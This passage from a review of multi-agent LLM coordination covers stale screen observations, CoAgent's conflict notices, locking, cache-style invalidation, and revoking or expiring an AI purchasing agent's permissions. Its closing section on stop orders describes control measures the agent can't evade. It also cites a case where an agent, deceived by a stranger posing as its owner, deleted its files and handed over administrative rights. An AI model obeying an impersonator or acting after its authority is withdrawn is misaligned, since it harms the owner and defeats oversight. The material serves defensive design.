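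Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs with nothing extra, 2 of 16 with the reminder, and 15 of 16 with the current location. With only the reminder, it followed the link in 1 of 16 runs. ConcordBench's agents likewise did better with a comparison than with an alert. The clinic agents had at most 48 actions, so some of the benefit may come from not having to open another page.

In a second task, the agent approves an insurance payment. The right amount is the claim minus the deductible, or the policy's limit if that is lower. Suppose the claim is 1,000, the deductible is 100, and the limit falls from 800 to 600 after the agent has looked it up. The agent should approve 600, but it will approve 800 if it uses the old limit. Showing the current policy at the approval step raised Claude Sonnet 5's successes from 1 to 9 out of 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 0 to 5.

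Claude Opus 5 got all ten claims right without the display because it looked up the policy again every time. The instructions for this task mention the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted the lookups, but the instructions for the clinic task contain no such hint. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that checks in one application will check in another.

The clinic result remained statistically significant after correction for all twelve tests in the paper. Sonnet's gain was significant only in its own planned test, and Gemini's was not significant. Kadu and colleagues showed the agent the value itself and did not test showing the date someone last reviewed it. A date would probably work more like the reminder, because the agent would still have to look up the value.

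### Looking while the model reasons

Agents that work from screenshots usually take one per step, on a fixed schedule. Su and colleagues added NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen continuously. It interrupts the agent's reasoning when a dialog, an error or a new page appears, cancels a click if its target has gone, and triggers the next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled. In one colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a cyan square. By then the squares had moved and the click would have landed on an orange one, so NightWatch cancelled it.

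On the OSWorld desktop tasks, NightWatch cut the share of steps with an outdated action from 17.4 to 8.3 per cent for the larger of two agents. The success rate hardly changed, at 68.0 per cent against 66.3, probably because most of those screens change only when the user acts. On 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, the larger agent's success rate rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent, while the smaller agent's stayed at 34.7. Results varied by four or five points between runs, so the 4.7-point gain is uncertain.

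The evidence that NightWatch prevents misplaced clicks is stronger. When the researchers disabled its ability to cancel clicks, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent. Checking again before acting is not enough if the check is crude. A rival method compared the pixels around the target just before each click, and success on the web tasks fell to 33.3 per cent because the method treated harmless refreshes as changes that mattered.

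An interrupted agent has to restart its reasoning, so NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the model can reason. Schneider and colleagues instead add each new observation to the model's context while it is still reasoning, so it can adjust its reasoning without starting over. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play simple games that kept running while it reasoned.

In the game Snake, adding these observations raised the average score across six settings by about 10 points, compared with real-time training alone. Most of that gain came from one setting, the slowest version of the tasks used in training, where the score rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The gain in the other five settings was between 0 and 10 points. At the fastest speeds, the model probably had too little time to use what it saw. This experiment does not show whether the method would help a large model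 doing office work.

### Working on separate copies

Agents can also avoid interfering with one another by working on separate copies and merging them at the end. Programmers have long done this, and their tools detect when two people have edited the same line. But if one person renames a function and another adds a call to its old name on a different line, the tools merge both edits without reporting a conflict, and the program fails.

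The evidence on separate copies is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and Neubig in which a team with separate copies scored 63.3 per cent, a team without them 55.5, and a single agent 57.2. In the STORM experiments, teams with separate copies did worse than a single agent on Commit0-Lite, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they did better on a set of tasks that required writing code from research papers. STORM's advantage over separate copies grew as files depended more on one another, which suggests that copies suit work that can be split into independent parts.

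Agents don't always have a usable copy to work on. An agent repairing a live Kubernetes system, for example, has to change that system and see what happens. Forbidding agents to write to the same objects wouldn't have prevented the faulty trial deployment either, because the two agents wrote to different objects and the mistake came from what they had read.

### Why locks and restarts cost so much

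Databases have two standard methods for keeping shared records consistent. With *locking*, a program locks whatever it reads or writes and holds the locks until it has finished. Several programs can hold a read lock on the same record, but only one can hold a write lock, and only while no other program is reading it. With *optimistic control*, each program works without locks, and the database checks at the end whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program starts again.

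Both methods work well when a job takes milliseconds. But a language-model agent may reason for minutes, and everyone who needs the data it has locked must wait. Agents also read a lot of data before they act, which leads to *deadlock*. Suppose two agents have read the same settings file and now want to change it. Neither can make its change until the other releases its read lock, and both keep their locks while they wait. The software has to cancel one of them and discard its work.

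Optimistic control discards work too. If the agent with ten files has to restart after every change, and each attempt has the same 63 per cent chance of failing, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, so a one-minute task takes nearly three minutes. Repeating a five-millisecond job as often would cause no noticeable delay.

Optimistic control also keeps a program's changes private until the final check. An agent debugging a live system can't work that way, because it has to see the effect of each change before choosing the next.

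### How CoAgent lets agents repair their own work

Lyu and colleagues propose telling an agent about a conflict and letting it decide what to repair. Unlike a database program, a language model can often judge whether a change matters to its plan. Their system, CoAgent, sits between the agents and the tools they use and works as follows:

1. At launch, CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order.
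2. Each tool declares what it reads and what it changes. If a change is reversible, the tool also prepares a way to undo it before making it.
3. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later ones.
4. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context.
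5. The later agent decides whether the change affects its plan. If so, it redoes only the actions that depended on the old value.
6. If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent has changed the same thing, CoAgent undoes the later change where necessary and puts the two in the right order.
7. If a tool can't undo its action, as with an email or a payment, CoAgent makes the agent wait until every earlier agent has finished.

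Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because notices in both directions could go on forever. Suppose x and y are both 8, agent A must set x to half of y, and agent B must set y to half of x. If both start at once, each writes 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on without end. If A comes first in the order, it writes 4 and stops. B is notified that x is now 4, changes y to 2, and stops, which gives the same result as running A and then B.

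In the Kubernetes case, CoAgent put the repairing agent first. When that agent changed the image, the other agent received a notice, reread the image and corrected its trial deployment with a single command. The agents finished both tasks in 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when they ran one after the other, 53.1 with locking and 63.7 with optimistic control. Without coordination, they took 31.8 seconds but got the wrong result.

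Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times with each method. Five pairs came from simulated office work and five from Kubernetes.

| Method | Speed relative to one after another | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 | Only 13% of trials gave a correct result |
| Locking | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
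| CoAgent | 1.4 | Correctness about 5% below one after another |

Optimistic concurrency control used 83 per cent more billed tokens than running the agents one at a time, and CoAgent used 15 per cent more.

These figures come from tasks that the researchers paired so that the agents would conflict. If conflicts were rare, uncoordinated agents would pass far more often, and locks and restarts would waste less. Each trial also had only two agents, both running the same inexpensive model. The result supports using notices instead of locks and restarts when agents often conflict, but it doesn't show how well CoAgent would work with a hundred agents.

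### When a notice is late, lost or misjudged

CoAgent's safety depends on the agent correctly judging whether a notice matters, and in 5 of the 100 trials the agent got this wrong. Lyu and colleagues prove that the result will match the fixed order, but they assume that every agent judges its notices correctly and acts only through registered tools. If a person edits the live system by hand, CoAgent doesn't detect the change, so it sends no notice.

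The proof also assumes that notices arrive before the agent's next round of reasoning. This is reasonable when CoAgent attaches them to the results of tool calls on one computer, but less so for agents in different places on a poor link. Suppose a task depends on one notice, the link loses a tenth of all notices, and the agent misjudges 5 per cent of those it gets. The lost notices lower the chance of a correct result from 95 to about 86 per cent. Sending the notice twice would raise it to about 94 per cent, unless the whole link is down. The experiments included no lost notices, so CoAgent is untested on links that lose them.

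*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) borrows a method that processors use to keep their copies of shared memory consistent. When one agent changes a document, the software marks the other agents' copies as invalid, and each agent fetches a new copy only when it next needs one. No agent may reason from an outdated copy for more than K steps, and this limit can protect an agent that never gets the notice that its copy is invalid.

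If an agent's software counts the steps since it last fetched the document, the agent can keep to such a limit even when it misses the message that its copy is invalid. But if it can't reach the shared document when it hits the limit, it has to stop or break the limit, which is the choice the CAP theorem describes. The right limit also depends on how long a step takes and how fast the document changes. With one-minute steps and a limit of five steps, a document that changes at random every ten minutes on average has a 39 per cent chance of changing before the agent must look again.

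Parakhin checked the rules by computer for three agents, covering about 2,400 possible states. The claim that they save 84 to 95 per cent of the text agents would otherwise receive repeatedly comes from simulations without real language models. The analysis also leaves out races between messages in transit, so it doesn't show what happens when news of a change arrives late.

### A stop order that comes too late

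An instruction to stop can also fail to arrive. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent reserves equipment at 13:50 and places the order in the supplier's queue. At 14:00 a manager cancels the task. The agent acknowledges the cancellation, the manager withdraws the agent's access, and the agent shuts down. At 14:10 the supplier's system reaches the order and completes the purchase, because the cancellation never reached the supplier.

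Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a case like this to show that cancelling a task, withdrawing access and closing the program don't prove, even together, that the work has stopped. In MCP and A2A, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that how much withdrawing a permission can still prevent depends on how far the work has gone. Withdrawal can stop the agent from reading a confidential file again, but it can't take back a copy the agent has already sent.

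Zhu and Wang propose checking the permission again just before the supplier completes the purchase. The company first records that the old permission has ended, so that nobody can issue new ones under it. Each supplier then rejects actions that depend on it, much as a storage system rejects an old fencing token. The company must also account for every order still in transit. If evidence is missing, the system reports the outcome as unknown, and it never treats a long silence as proof that the agent has stopped.

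In a small test suite without real suppliers, the system accepted a late action in three runs without the last-moment check and refused it in four runs with the check. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that businesses would install it on both sides. The supplier also has to learn that the permission has ended, and will go on accepting orders if that message is lost as well.

### Permission that lapses unless renewed

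A permission can expire by itself, like a lease. Zhu and Wang note that short-lived permissions, or ones that a regular signal keeps alive, limit how long an agent can act after it loses contact with its controller. The drawback is that a slow link can stop an agent that nobody wanted to stop.

Suppose the company sends the purchasing agent a new permission every minute, each valid for a fixed time after the company issues it. In the table's first case, the company wants the agent to stop at 14:00, but the link fails just after the 13:58 permission arrives and comes back at 15:00. In the second case, the company wants the agent to carry on, but messages sent between 14:00 and 15:00 take six minutes to arrive.

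| Permission | Link dead, company wants a stop | Link slow, company wants work to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts until revoked | Agent works 60 minutes too long | No interruption |
| Lapses after 5 minutes | 3 minutes too long | Agent idle for 56 minutes |
| Lapses after 10 minutes | 8 minutes too long | No interruption |

The slow link delays each permission by six minutes, so a five-minute permission expires before it arrives. A ten-minute permission arrives with four minutes left, and the next one arrives a minute later. The term should therefore be longer than the delays the company expects on a working link, but no longer than the company can tolerate an agent working after it should have stopped.

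The choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a minute of unwanted orders does 20 times as much harm as a minute of idleness, the five-minute term is better than permission that lasts until revoked, as long as there is at least one undelivered stop for every 20 such slow spells. For an agent that keeps a hospital's records available, a needless halt might be the worse mistake. The figures here are only arithmetic, and Zhu and Wang's tests don't measure the harm done when permissions lapse on a slow link.

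Someone other than the agent has to enforce the expiry. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that instructions and training can't reliably make an agent stop, so stopping it requires controls that it can't alter or get around. In the purchasing example, the supplier would refuse any order whose permission had expired, even if the agent believed the permission was still valid.

The same paper describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop orders and renewals therefore need proof of who sent them. Even with that proof, anyone able to block the link could halt an agent whose permission lapses unless it is renewed. An agent might also lose its permission halfway through moving a database and leave the database in a worse condition than if it had never started or had finished.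 The company should decide beforehand which jobs the agent may complete after its permission lapses and which it must undo.
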